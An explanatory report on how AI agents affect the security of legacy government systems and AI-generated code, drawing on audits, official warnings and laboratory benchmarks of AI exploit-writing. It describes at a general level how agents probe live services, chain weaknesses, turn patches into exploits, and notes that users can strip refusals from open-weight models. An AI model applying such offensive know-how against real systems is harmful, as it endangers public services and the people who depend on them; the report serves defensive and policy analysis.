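# Government software and AI-assisted attackers: the security of legacy code and AI-generated code

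## Background: how software is broken into and where AI enters

Governments pay benefits, collect taxes and keep court records with software, some of it decades old. Like all software, it contains mistakes, and some of them let outsiders read, change or block things they should have no access to. Finding such a mistake and working out how to use it used to take a skilled person days or months. Since about 2024, attackers and defenders have used AI systems built on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text and computer code, which can produce both) for a growing part of that work. Language models also write new software, including for governments. In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use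 in attacks, and that assumptions about cyber risk could now go out of date within months.

### The life of one flaw

In an invented example, a volunteer programmer in 2009 adds a feature to a free software component that stores uploaded documents. Many websites use this component, including a national benefits site where claimants upload payslips and medical letters. When a claimant reopens a letter, the browser sends the letter's number and the component returns the letter. The programmer forgot to make the component check that the letter belongs to the person requesting it.

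That omission is a vulnerability, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The CVE Program is an international effort to catalogue such flaws. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a mistake that doesn't affect security should not count as a vulnerability, but an insecure default setting should. The omission also belongs to a weakness class, or type of coding mistake. Programmers have left out permission checks in many unrelated products, and a public list called CWE gives each such type a number. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness class, roughly as one patient's illness is a case of a disease.

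For years the flaw does no harm, because honest claimants ask only for their own letters, and the site works and passes its tests. Harm begins when someone writes an exploit, an input or program that uses the vulnerability, in this case to collect other people's letters. The flaw is called a zero-day if someone has found it before the component's maintainers (the people who look after it) have released a fix, whether or not anyone has exploited it yet.

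In 2026 a security researcher notices the omission and tells the maintainers privately. By custom, the researcher then keeps the details private for a fixed period, commonly 90 days, so that the fix can come out first. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, that this custom is based on the assumption that discovery is rare. They cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. The maintainers confirm the report, then write, test and publish a patch, a software change meant to remove the vulnerability. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, however, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes left part of the flaw in place.

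The patch comes with a CVE record, an entry in the public international list of disclosed vulnerabilities. The record contains at least an identifying number, a description and one public reference, and every product that contains the faulty component shares it. The component gets a record because it is publicly available. The CVE Program's rules exclude products that never were, so the program would have advised against a record if the agency's contractor had made the same mistake in code written only for the benefits site. Vulnerabilities in code that agencies commission for their own use therefore seldom appear in the list.

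The flaw is now a known vulnerability, but it stays in the benefits site until someone installs the patch. Agency staff first have to learn that their site contains the component. They then test the patch on a copy of the site and plan how to undo it if something breaks. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team of the EU institutions, puts the usual patching cycle in large organisations at 30 to 60 days. Patching can take much longer on a legacy system, which is one still in use although its software, hardware or language is outdated, unsupported or hard to change. Suppose the benefits site runs a 2012 version of the component and the maintainers have patched only recent versions. The agency must then upgrade the component before it can patch, and anything else that depends on the old version may stop working.

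Once attackers have used or tried to use a flaw, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can add it to its known-exploited list. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a listed flaw must have a CVE number, reliable evidence of an attack and a clear remedy. If a product can no longer be updated, the remedy may be to take it off the network. Failed attacks count as evidence, even against decoy systems, but scanning for the flaw does not, and neither does a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw without attacking anyone. US federal civilian agencies have to act on the list. In June 2026 CISA (2026) revised the rules behind it, telling those agencies to repair high-risk flaws faster and put off lower-risk repairs.

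### Time to fix, time to deploy, time to exploit

Three intervals describe a vulnerability's history. Time to fix runs from the report to the patch. Time to deploy runs from the patch to its installation on a given system. Time to exploit runs from disclosure to the first attack, although some sources count it from the patch. It is negative if the first attack comes before disclosure.

A system is exposed from the first working exploit until the patch is installed. Suppose the researcher reports the flaw on day 0, the maintainers publish the patch and the CVE record together on day 60, and the agency installs the patch on day 100. Time to fix is then 60 days and time to deploy is 40. The length of the benefits site's exposure depends on when the attacker first has a working exploit, and in this example the attacker uses it that same day.

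| First working exploit | Time to exploit | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A year before the report (day −365) | −425 days | 465 |
| While the maintainers write the patch (day 20) | −40 days | 80 |
| Just after the patch appears (day 62) | 2 days | 38 |
| After the agency has patched (day 110) | 50 days | 0 |

When the patch and disclosure fall on the same day, the days exposed equal time to deploy minus time to exploit, or zero if the result is negative. If the maintainers halve their time to fix, the site's exposure to the attackers in the first two rows falls by 30 days. Its exposure to an attacker who works from the published patch stays the same, because that attacker also starts earlier, and only faster installation can reduce it. A system that cannot take the patch stays exposed until its owner disconnects it or puts some other barrier in front of it.

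To break into an exposed site, an attacker still has to find it, get the exploit to it and avoid detection. Outsiders usually don't know when an exploit first worked. Public data record only the first attack that somebody noticed, so the period of exposure often begins earlier than the data indicate.

### Where AI can help an attacker

Most of the AI systems in this report are agents, which are language models that plan and carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Ordinary software gives the model a goal, runs the command it proposes, returns the output and prompts it for the next step, until the task is done or the budget runs out. Some programs, called agentic offensive frameworks, direct several agents through the stages of an intrusion. Developers often built these frameworks first for authorised security testing.

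In the invented case, an AI agent could have been involved at several points. The component's code is public, so an agent could have read all of it and noticed the missing check at any time since such agents have existed. Older tools also searched code automatically, but they raised so many false alarms that, as Lbath and colleagues describe, human experts had to sort the results and prove which were real. Agents now do part of that sorting.

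Outsiders usually cannot see code that an agency wrote for itself, but an AI agent can still probe the live service by sending requests, studying the responses and deciding what to try next. CERT-EU built a set of such agents from publicly available models and found that, unlike traditional scanners, they could link several small weaknesses into one usable attack path.

Attackers can also use a patch to break into systems that have not installed it, because the patch reveals where the flaw was. Comparing the software before and after a patch used to be slow work for specialists, which gave defenders time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that models built by their employer, the AI company Anthropic, can now turn some patches into working exploits within hours. They expect the heaviest damage where patching is slow or difficult. Attackers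 may not even need a patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), a post on the security weblog schneier.com, relays the account of a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch was out, starting from a rough idea of what the flaw concerned.

One person can run many AI agents against many targets, and an agent that usually fails is still useful to an attacker if each attempt costs little. AI can also help with intrusions that patching does not prevent because they need no software flaw, such as those that use stolen passwords.

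Open-weight models partly determine who can do all this, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision. The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, refuse requests and ban accounts. Those controls don't apply to an open-weight model that users run themselves, and users can also remove the refusals trained into it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in AISI's cyber tests. Open-weight models also have legitimate uses, such as letting an agency search confidential code on its own machines without sending it to anyone.

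### Where AI can help a defender

The maintainers could have run the same search first, either in a later check of old code or, had the tools existed, before releasing the feature in 2009. AI can also draft the patch, test whether it removes the flaw, and write temporary rules that block or detect attacks until the patch is in place. CERT-EU's agents propose a finished code change for each flaw they confirm. The essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) anticipates organisations repairing other companies' products themselves, without waiting for the vendor.

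AI does not help attackers and defenders equally, because an attacker needs only one working exploit and can discard failed attempts, while a defender has to check every reported flaw and make sure that no fix breaks the service. AI can speed up finding flaws and writing patches far more easily than the last stage, when someone must decide whether a system, such as one that handles benefits, can safely go offline. For old systems, this stage is often the longest.

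### Two claims to test

One claim is that old code may fail because AI makes its hidden flaws easy to find while its owners remain slow to patch. Slow patching did less harm when few people could find the flaws, and installing patches the next day would reduce the harm from easier discovery. In the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse writes that skilled people using AI are showing that they can exploit technical debt at scale. Technical debt is the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains before durable products. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the agency also cautioned that some legacy technology may no longer be viable if nobody can secure it.

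The opposing view is that every flaw found and fixed is gone for good, so the same search will make old code safer. CERT-EU holds this view for the long run, though it is alarmed about the present. Much depends on whether old code has few enough serious flaws that they eventually run out, and on whether the fixes ever reach the old systems.

The other claim concerns AI-generated code, meaning code written mainly by a language model, with or without human review. Such code may fail because it repeats known mistakes and because models write it faster than people can review it. Models learn from existing code, where the missing permission check is a common flaw. If a model repeats it in the custom software of fifty agencies, the result is fifty separate flaws, with no shared component to patch and probably no CVE record to alert anyone.

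The Five Eyes cyber security agencies, however, expect that AI can improve software quality by catching mistakes before release and by making it easier to write in memory-safe languages, such as Rust or Java, which prevent a large class of memory errors. Those languages would not have protected the benefits site, because its flaw was a missing permission check, not a memory error. A programmer or a model can omit such a check in any language.

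### Kinds of evidence, and why they disagree

Audits cover actual government systems, but they usually focus more on age, support and management than on the code itself. Laboratory tests measure whether an AI system can find or exploit a flaw, but on targets prepared in advance. AISI's simulated networks, for instance, have no active defenders. Bug-hunting on software in real use is more realistic, but many of the reports come from the companies that built the models, and much of the software is open source. Public records such as the CVE list cover far more products, but most entries omit which tool found the flaw, and the records include little of the custom code that agencies depend on.

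Incident reports cover only the real attacks that a victim or an investigator noticed and chose to disclose. Studies of AI-generated code can count mistakes without showing that an attacker could reach them. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences and found no source that had tested any of them against an attacker using a language model. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defence.

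Some disagreements arise from different ways of measuring. The security firm Mandiant estimates that the average time from patch to first observed attack has fallen to minus seven days. Lbath and colleagues use the median time from CVE record to entry in the known-exploited list and find no shortening. Both can be right. If attackers reach nine flaws 30 days after the patch and a tenth a year before it, the average is minus nine and a half days, even though nine of the ten patches came out before the attacks. Mandiant's average therefore does not show that attacks typically precede the patch, as CERT-EU takes it to mean.

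Other disagreements are about what is happening in practice. Laboratory tests can show that an exploit is possible within hours of a patch, while public records show attackers moving no faster than before. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations. Defenders may be handling the larger number of flaws as quickly as they handled the smaller number, or attackers may still make little use of AI, or use it in ways that the catalogues don't record. They write that the records are not yet enough to distinguish between the two.

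## What audits found in old government systems

The case against old government code depends on its owners being slow to repair it. Auditors have examined how these systems are maintained for years, mostly because of concerns about cost and reliability. They collect inventories, question officials and score systems against a checklist, so their reports list weaknesses rather than attacks.

### Eleven American systems

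For *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked 24 major federal agencies to each name the three legacy systems that most needed modernising, and received 69 nominations. It scored each system on 16 attributes, including age, vendor support, programming language, security risk and running costs, and selected the 11 with the highest scores. The public version of the report omits the systems' names. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director in charge, explains in the GAO podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that publishing them would create a target list. He says the systems' functions include processing taxes, handling biometric data and controlling dams and power plants in the western states.

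| Agency | Age (years) | Hardware and software supported | Outdated language | Modernisation plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | Yes | Partial, finish planned for 2031 |
| Commerce | 30 | Unknown | No | Partial |
| Defense | 60 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | No | Full, finish planned for September 2026 |
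| Interior | 23 | No | Yes | Full, finish planned for August 2027 |
| Transportation | 31 | No | Yes | Partial, finish planned for 2030 |
| Treasury (first system) | 59 | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Treasury (second system) | 51 | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | No | Full, finish planned for December 2028 |

Seven of the 11 systems run with known vulnerabilities. One belongs to the Environmental Protection Agency, which cannot remove the flaws in its obsolete hardware without modernising the system. Only four of the 11 lack vendor support, and the status of a fifth is unknown, so at least two of the seven vulnerable systems run on supported products, for which patches probably exist.

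The agencies nominated their worst systems and the auditors kept the worst of those, so the figure of seven in 11 can't be applied to the federal government as a whole. The auditors also didn't score any new systems for comparison, so their ranking can't show whether replacing an old system leaves an agency with fewer known flaws.

GAO considers a plan complete if it includes milestones, a description of the work and details of what will happen to the old system. Three of the 11 systems had complete plans. Seven of the other eight were already being rebuilt, including the Defense Department's, which had no plan at all. Walsh particularly worries that an agency could never work out how to switch off the old system and end up maintaining two. That would be bad for security because the agency would have to patch both.

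Agencies have made slow progress since the previous edition in 2019. By February 2025 they had finished modernising three of the ten systems GAO picked that year, which FedScoop places at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense. They expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had set no date for the last. Four of the 11 systems in the 2025 ranking had also appeared in the 2019 review. Nearly a decade ago GAO asked the White House budget office to make agencies identify the systems that need modernising, and the office has not done so. GAO then turned to Congress, which had not passed legislation on this by February 2026.

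### Old code and unmaintained code

Age alone is a poor guide to the condition of these systems. The oldest of the 11, at the Defense Department, is 60 years old and has supported hardware and software, while the youngest, at the Interior Department, is 23 and lacks that support. The six systems with support average 48.5 years old, and the four without it average about 34. These averages are not evidence that age protects a system, because a younger system could make the list only by scoring badly on something other than age, such as support.

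Code does not wear out, and a program that programmers have kept correcting for forty years can be sounder than one written last month, provided they still have the time, skills and tests to do it properly. But everything around the code deteriorates: the vendor drops the product, the people who understood it retire, and attackers learn techniques that its designers never considered.

The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) counts a system as legacy if it relies on an end-of-life product, is no longer supported by its supplier, cannot be updated, no longer justifies its cost, or is otherwise too risky. The definition does not include age. Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, uses a far wider definition. Matthews (2026), in *US has cyber attack time bomb, says ex-White House chief*, quotes her as including anything more than five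 years old, along with anything its owners cannot patch or properly monitor. By that measure most governments run on legacy technology, so the term is no longer useful as a warning.

The British review found that most central government moves to the cloud had copied existing systems across with minimal re-engineering. Such a system runs on modern, well-maintained servers but still contains the old code and whatever flaws it had.

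### British and Australian counts

In March 2024, UK government departments reported at least 228 legacy systems and rated 63 of them red, meaning that operational or security problems were likely and would be serious. These figures appear in *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the UK Parliament. The departments rated their own systems, and the auditors say the assessments behind the ratings were not detailed.

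The officials running GovAssure, a stricter scheme, left out legacy systems because many of the recommended controls could not apply to them. Under GovAssure, 35 departments assessed 72 systems that their most important services depend on, and independent reviewers checked 58 of them. The reviewers found basic controls at a low level across departments, including keeping track of their equipment and software, monitoring it for intruders and planning what to do after an attack. The most reliable British evidence therefore covers only systems that are not legacy. Departments that struggle to protect their newer systems are unlikely to protect the old ones better, though GovAssure did not test this.

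The State of digital government review surveyed 120 public organisations and estimated that legacy systems made up about 28% of the systems in central government, on average. Estimates for individual organisations ranged from 10% to 60%, and some police forces reached 70%. About 15% of respondents could not give an estimate. The 28% average is separate from the share of legacy systems with a red rating, which was also 28% (63 of 228). The average was up from an estimated 26% in 2023, but the rise means little because so many organisations were guessing.

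The number of assessed systems has since grown from 228. TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology* reports 319, of which nearly a quarter are red-rated. The headline misstates this figure, which is a share of the systems that went through the legacy risk assessment, not of all government systems. The increase doesn't show that the government's technology got worse, because departments find more legacy systems when they search harder.

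Australia's best-known figure comes from a survey by the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber and signals intelligence agency, not an audit. In 2025, 59% of Australian government entities told the directorate that legacy technology was affecting their ability to put key security controls in place, according to Information Age's *AI agents are raising the stakes for Australia's legacy IT* (2026). Because this is a share of organisations, an entity with one troublesome old server counts the same as one with hundreds, and the figure cannot be compared with Britain's 28%. Unlike most legacy counts, however, it concerns security directly.

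### Why repair takes so long

Suppose the benefits site in the earlier example relies on a 45-year-old program to calculate what each claimant is owed, and someone reports a flaw in that program. The delays that follow result mostly from reasonable decisions by the people involved.

If the flaw is in a product the agency bought, such as the operating system, the agency looks for a patch. The vendor may have stopped making them or may no longer exist. Walsh has seen manufacturers go out of business and leave agencies without even spare parts. If there is no patch, the agency can pay for special support, if anyone offers it, put a barrier in front of the system, or replace it.

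If the flaw is in the agency's own program, the agency needs someone who can write the fix. Both of the Treasury's systems on GAO's list use COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, and assembly language, which is specific to one type of processor. Fewer and fewer people can work in either language, and many of those who knew these systems have retired. Security staff are scarce too. The National Audit Office found that in 2023–24 one in three cyber security posts in UK central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff, and that 70% of the specialist security architects in post were temporary. When a contractor leaves after a year, the agency loses much of the knowledge it paid for them to gain.

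The programmer who takes on the job must then find out what else uses the program, and the documentation is often missing or wrong. Payton told Newsweek that the age of systems is less of a danger than organisations no longer understanding how the components interact. *Government tech debt is a national security risk* (2026), an opinion piece by the retired US rear admiral Mark Montgomery, describes federal agencies running three or four generations of technology at once. He writes that old databases sit beneath cloud services and that different contractors look after different layers, often without a shared map of the connections. The National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* quotes GAO on a taxpayer database at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), written in assembly language and COBOL, whose output many other tax processes use directly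 or indirectly. A small change to the format of that output could break a process that nobody had checked.

Automated tests would catch such breakages by running the code on known cases and comparing its answers with the right ones. Modern development teams usually write these tests alongside their code, but a program from the 1980s may have none, in which case the team has to write them before making the fix. For the benefits program, the team might run a month of past claims through the old and corrected versions and account for every difference. Some differences will be errors in the fix. Others will be old quirks that a caseworker or another program relies on, and the team may need a policy official to decide what the right answer should have been.

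Then the agency has to install the fix, which may mean stopping the system. The British review's list of recent failures includes a May 2024 problem at the tax authority, HMRC, that left half a million people without their Child Benefit payment. To a manager with such a case in mind, waiting usually looks safer, because everyone would notice an interruption and the flaw may never be exploited.

An agency that cannot patch a system can try to control who logs in to it instead, but old login methods make this harder. A program that accepts only a short password cannot also ask for a code from the user's phone. Many agencies now want to go further and adopt zero trust, in which systems verify every request, even from inside the agency's own network. Walsh says eight of the 11 systems on GAO's list cannot do this, and agencies must have it in place by 2033. The foreword to the UK government's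 *Government Cyber Action Plan*, published in January 2026, acknowledges that modern security measures often cannot defend legacy systems.

### The money

The US federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, and agencies typically report spending about 80% of that on operating and maintaining existing systems. GAO gave the same share in 2019, when planned spending was just over $90 billion. Matthews reports that GAO's Dave Hinchman repeated the 80% figure in November 2026 and mentioned an IRS database from 1970 that still holds Americans' tax records.

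The 80% that goes to operations and maintenance covers every existing system, including ones that agencies bought last year, and pays for much besides security. People often overlook this. Montgomery, for example, writes that the government spends $80 billion a year simply to keep old systems secure. A high share is also normal for large organisations, though it tends to be higher in government. The British review puts it at 67–70% in heavily regulated private industries and nearer 60% among the companies best at digital technology, compared with 70–85% in public bodies such as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions and NHS England.

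A British estimate comes closer to the cost of old technology itself. According to the National Audit Office, the UK government estimated in 2019 that nearly half of its £4.7 billion IT spending went on keeping legacy systems running. The digital government review adds that legacy systems often cost three to four times as much to maintain as modern equivalents, and cites HMRC's contracts for its COBOL systems.

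Old systems use up money that could replace them, and what is left is easy to divert. Half of the respondents to the British survey said budgets for fixing legacy systems frequently go to something else. The vehicle licensing agency, for instance, had to spend such funds on changes for electric vehicles and postponed its modernisation. Ministers had set aside £1.3 billion for departments' cyber security and legacy IT from 2021, yet in March 2024 departments still had no fully funded plans for 120 of their 228 legacy systems. The Record describes the January 2026 action plan, which does not aim to replace them all, as an attempt to manage the risk by building an inventory of ageing systems and their vulnerabilities. It quotes an expert who doubts the plan can achieve much without more funding. In Australia, a think-tank report cited by Information Age blames governance as much as technology: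 who is responsible for replacing a system, who pays, and whether a replacement exists.

### How long governments take to fix a flaw

Few governments publish how quickly they repair flaws. The UK government released some figures in February 2026, in *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*. A central service scans the internet-facing systems of 6,000 public bodies for about 1,000 types of vulnerability, alerts the owner and follows the case until the flaw is fixed. The median time to fix flaws related to domain names fell by 84%, from 50 days to 8. For all other vulnerabilities, it fell by about 40%, from 53 days to 32.

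The gap between 8 and 32 days makes sense because correcting a domain name record, which tells browsers which machine a web address belongs to, may only require editing an entry, without testing an old program or waiting for a vendor. Software flaws take longer to fix, even with a central team pressing the owner to act.

Both medians start when the service alerts the owner, although the press release also describes the earlier two months as time in which a weakness could go unnoticed. If a flaw sat on a server for three years before the scanner found it, and staff fixed it a week after the alert, it counts as seven days. The medians therefore understate exposure. They also differ from the time to deploy defined earlier, which starts with the patch. They leave out anything the scanner cannot reach from the internet, such as a payments program inside a department. Half of the non-domain flaws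 took longer than 32 days to fix, but the median does not show how much longer, and any legacy systems in the data are probably in that slower half.

Still, 32 days is within CERT-EU's 30 to 60 days for large organisations, so British public bodies look typical where a central team finds the flaws for them. The trade press has cited a median of more than 360 days for governments. That figure cannot be compared with the British figures unless the study behind it sets out which flaws it covers and when it starts counting. A median for all the flaws in an agency's own code, many of them minor, would be much longer than one for urgent flaws on public websites.

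### Warnings from officials

In September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads cyber defence for the US military, told a conference in Washington that AI had caused a "tenfold" rise in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's ageing networks. Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's account, adds that some of these systems have had no major upgrade for nearly 30 years. Stanton blamed the department's practice of putting off maintenance year after year to fund weapons programmes first.

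This is testimony from someone well placed to know, not a measurement. The account gives no starting number, period or definition. AI does not add flaws to a network that nobody has upgraded since the 1990s, so Stanton may have meant that AI tools have found ten times as many flaws, or that attackers can now exploit ten times as many. These would call for different responses. If the Pentagon's own tools found the flaws, part of the increase is good news, provided somebody fixes them. The same article mentions a 2025 GAO review of 24 Pentagon IT programmes, which found that two had no cyber security risk strategy and four lacked plans for stronger defences. That review counted missing documents, so it cannot support or refute a claim about the number of flaws.

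Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave a similar warning in November 2026. He said leaders who had "got away with tech on the cheap" would have to explain themselves when shelves were empty and lights were out. He expected AI to let attackers find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a scale once unimaginable, as ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports. The agency's announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), directs the criticism at UK organisations in general and calls for urgent investment. This, too, is an expert's judgement, and Horne's job includes persuading organisations to spend more on security, so his warning, though worth considering, should be checked against data.

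The annual report that Horne was presenting predicts that attackers will use AI mainly to do more of what they already do, and less to find new vulnerabilities. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports that Horne had predicted in June that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit *known* flaws in legacy technology at scale. If these predictions are right, the most important flaws are the kind auditors already record, as in seven of GAO's 11 systems. Audits would offer much less guidance if AI turned out to be best at finding unknown flaws, because auditors can't count those.

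### Whether obscurity protects old systems

Old systems may also be harder to attack than new ones. Few hackers know COBOL or the mainframes (large central computers) that often run it, outsiders cannot obtain the code, and some of the machines are not connected to the internet. Walsh answered "Yes and no" when the host of GAO's podcast asked him whether this made old systems safer.

Walsh's example of old technology protecting a system was the Defense Department's former use of floppy disks for a third-level backup of its nuclear systems. An attacker abroad cannot reach a floppy disk in a drawer. Walsh also thinks that few hackers would bother to learn 1980s technology to get into a system that hardly anyone uses. But he expects China, Russia, Iran and North Korea to make the effort for a valuable target, and to find that it has vulnerabilities, as any system does, and no patches.

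A rare programming language protects a system only because attackers need time to learn it, and AI reduces that time. A model that can translate COBOL for an agency can presumably also explain it to an intruder. Payton goes further and says that generative AI has removed the need for criminals to understand programming at all, which is an overstatement for something as specialised as a tax mainframe. The states that Walsh names always had the least difficulty learning these languages, but AI is now making it easier for other attackers too.

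Keeping the code secret is a stronger protection, because an AI agent then has to probe the running system from outside, which is slower and easier to notice. The protection ends once someone steals a copy. Secrecy also keeps independent researchers from examining the code, so flaws they would have reported remain in it.

Isolation is the best protection of the three, where it exists. But an old system usually stays in use because other systems need its data, so they need a way to reach it. HMRC has had to add software to its COBOL systems so that they can exchange data with newer ones. An attacker who broke into a modern website could send requests through the same channel the site uses for legitimate ones. Walsh compares a traditional government network to a castle in which nobody checks identities past the gate. Some separation survives by accident. People can apply online for Pension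 Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes, but caseworkers then retype the details into several legacy systems. The retyping is wasteful, but it means the web form offers no direct route into those systems, although an attacker who took over a caseworker's computer would have one.

The argument therefore depends mostly on how many old systems are well isolated, which the British government does not know. The National Audit Office found that, because GovAssure left out legacy systems, the centre of government has no detailed assessment of how well departments have separated these systems from the rest of their networks.

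## Laboratory tests of AI finding and exploiting flaws

Researchers test how well an AI agent can find and exploit software flaws by giving it a target whose flaws they already know and checking its work against them. The target may be a real program with an old vulnerability, a program with newly planted flaws, or a simulated network that the agent has to take over from start to finish. A score means little unless the reader knows which kind of target the agent faced and how much help it had.

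### Reproducing known flaws

Fang, Bindu and colleagues ran one of the earliest such tests in 2024, in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. They gave 15 known vulnerabilities to an agent built on GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. It exploited 87% of them with the CVE description and 7% without it. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the gap is still relevant because many newer tests also tell the agent what the flaw is.

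CyberGym, a widely used benchmark by Wang, Shi and colleagues, contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. For each one, the AI agent receives the unpatched code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The agent succeeds if the input crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. An input that crashes both doesn't count, because it has triggered a different flaw.

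Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes CyberGym as a test of how well models find known flaws. This overstates what it tests, since the agent is given a description of what to look for. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the benchmark does not measure finding a vulnerability. It adds that the CyberGym paper reported 759 raw crashes, which people sorted through by hand to confirm nine zero-days, or about one for every 84 crashes.

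### From a crash to an exploit

A crash can take a service offline, but it doesn't give an attacker control of the machine. To gain control, attackers usually turn a memory error into small, dependable abilities, such as reading or changing a chosen piece of memory, and then combine these into a complete attack. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that when they tested Claude Mythos Preview, they were most concerned by its skill at this, and less by its ability to find complex flaws. Their employer, Anthropic, restricted the model to selected partners in April 2026.

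ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well AI agents can develop exploits. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it uses 41 vulnerabilities found after 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The agent is given the vulnerability and has to develop the exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The score is based on the milestones the agent reaches, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that it completed half of the exploits.

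The table below gives 2026 scores on both benchmarks. The scores for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 come from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as reported in *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) and by the journalists Baptista and Chen. The two older Claude scores come from the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview*, and the score for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, comes from NIST.

| Model | Access | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
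|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Closed | 66.6% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Closed, selected partners | 83.1% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Closed | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open-weight | – | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Open-weight | 84.5% | 54.4% |

GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5 on CyberGym but scores far below it on ExploitBench. In another set of exploit tasks, with a six-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 and Mythos 5 completed 247. This is probably because the best models now get similar scores on CyberGym but still differ in their ability to build a full exploit. GLM-5.3's training may also contribute. Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, and such training can raise scores on similar tests more than it improves skill on other tasks.

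Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that most of them measure exploit building. On these, Mythos Preview was a major advance, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but Epoch thought the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Laboratory evidence is therefore stronger on exploiting flaws than on finding them. This offers little reassurance about old government systems, because most of those on GAO's list have known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit without finding new ones.

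### Planted flaws: the AI Cyber Challenge

A model tested on public vulnerabilities may have read about the flaws, or even the fixes, during training. DARPA, the US military's research agency, avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by writing new flaws into existing open-source projects. It ran the competition to encourage systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help, and held the final with seven teams in August 2025. A system had to prove each flaw with an input that triggered it, then write a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program.

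DARPA's announcement of the results, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, reports that the final set 70 challenges in 54 million lines of code. Together, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. On average, they took 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

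The 54 flaws are the combined total for all seven teams, and no single system found them all. The $152 is the cost of running a system on a task and excludes the two years of engineering spent building it. Even so, the patching result deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the systems repaired about four in five of the flaws they found at a price almost any agency could pay.

But most agencies could not reproduce those conditions with an old program. The competition's projects came with source code that compiled and a set-up for running tests, so a system could try an input or a patch and see the result immediately. Staff might have to work out how to build and run a copy of a benefits program from the 1980s before such a system could start on it. The organisers had also devised the flaws, and mistakes that have survived decades of use may be harder to spot. Lbath and colleagues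 count results on planted flaws only as benchmark evidence, which on its own doesn't establish what a system can do with real software.

### Whole intrusions on simulated networks

An intrusion usually takes more than one exploit. The attacker has to explore the network, collect passwords, move from one machine to the next and keep track of what has worked. Britain's AISI tests these abilities in two ways.

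AISI has a set of short tasks that each test one skill, such as attacking a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. It used 70 of these tasks to compare open and closed models: 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with ten years or more in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The best models managed apprentice-level tasks in 2023, and AISI recorded the first successes at expert level in 2025.

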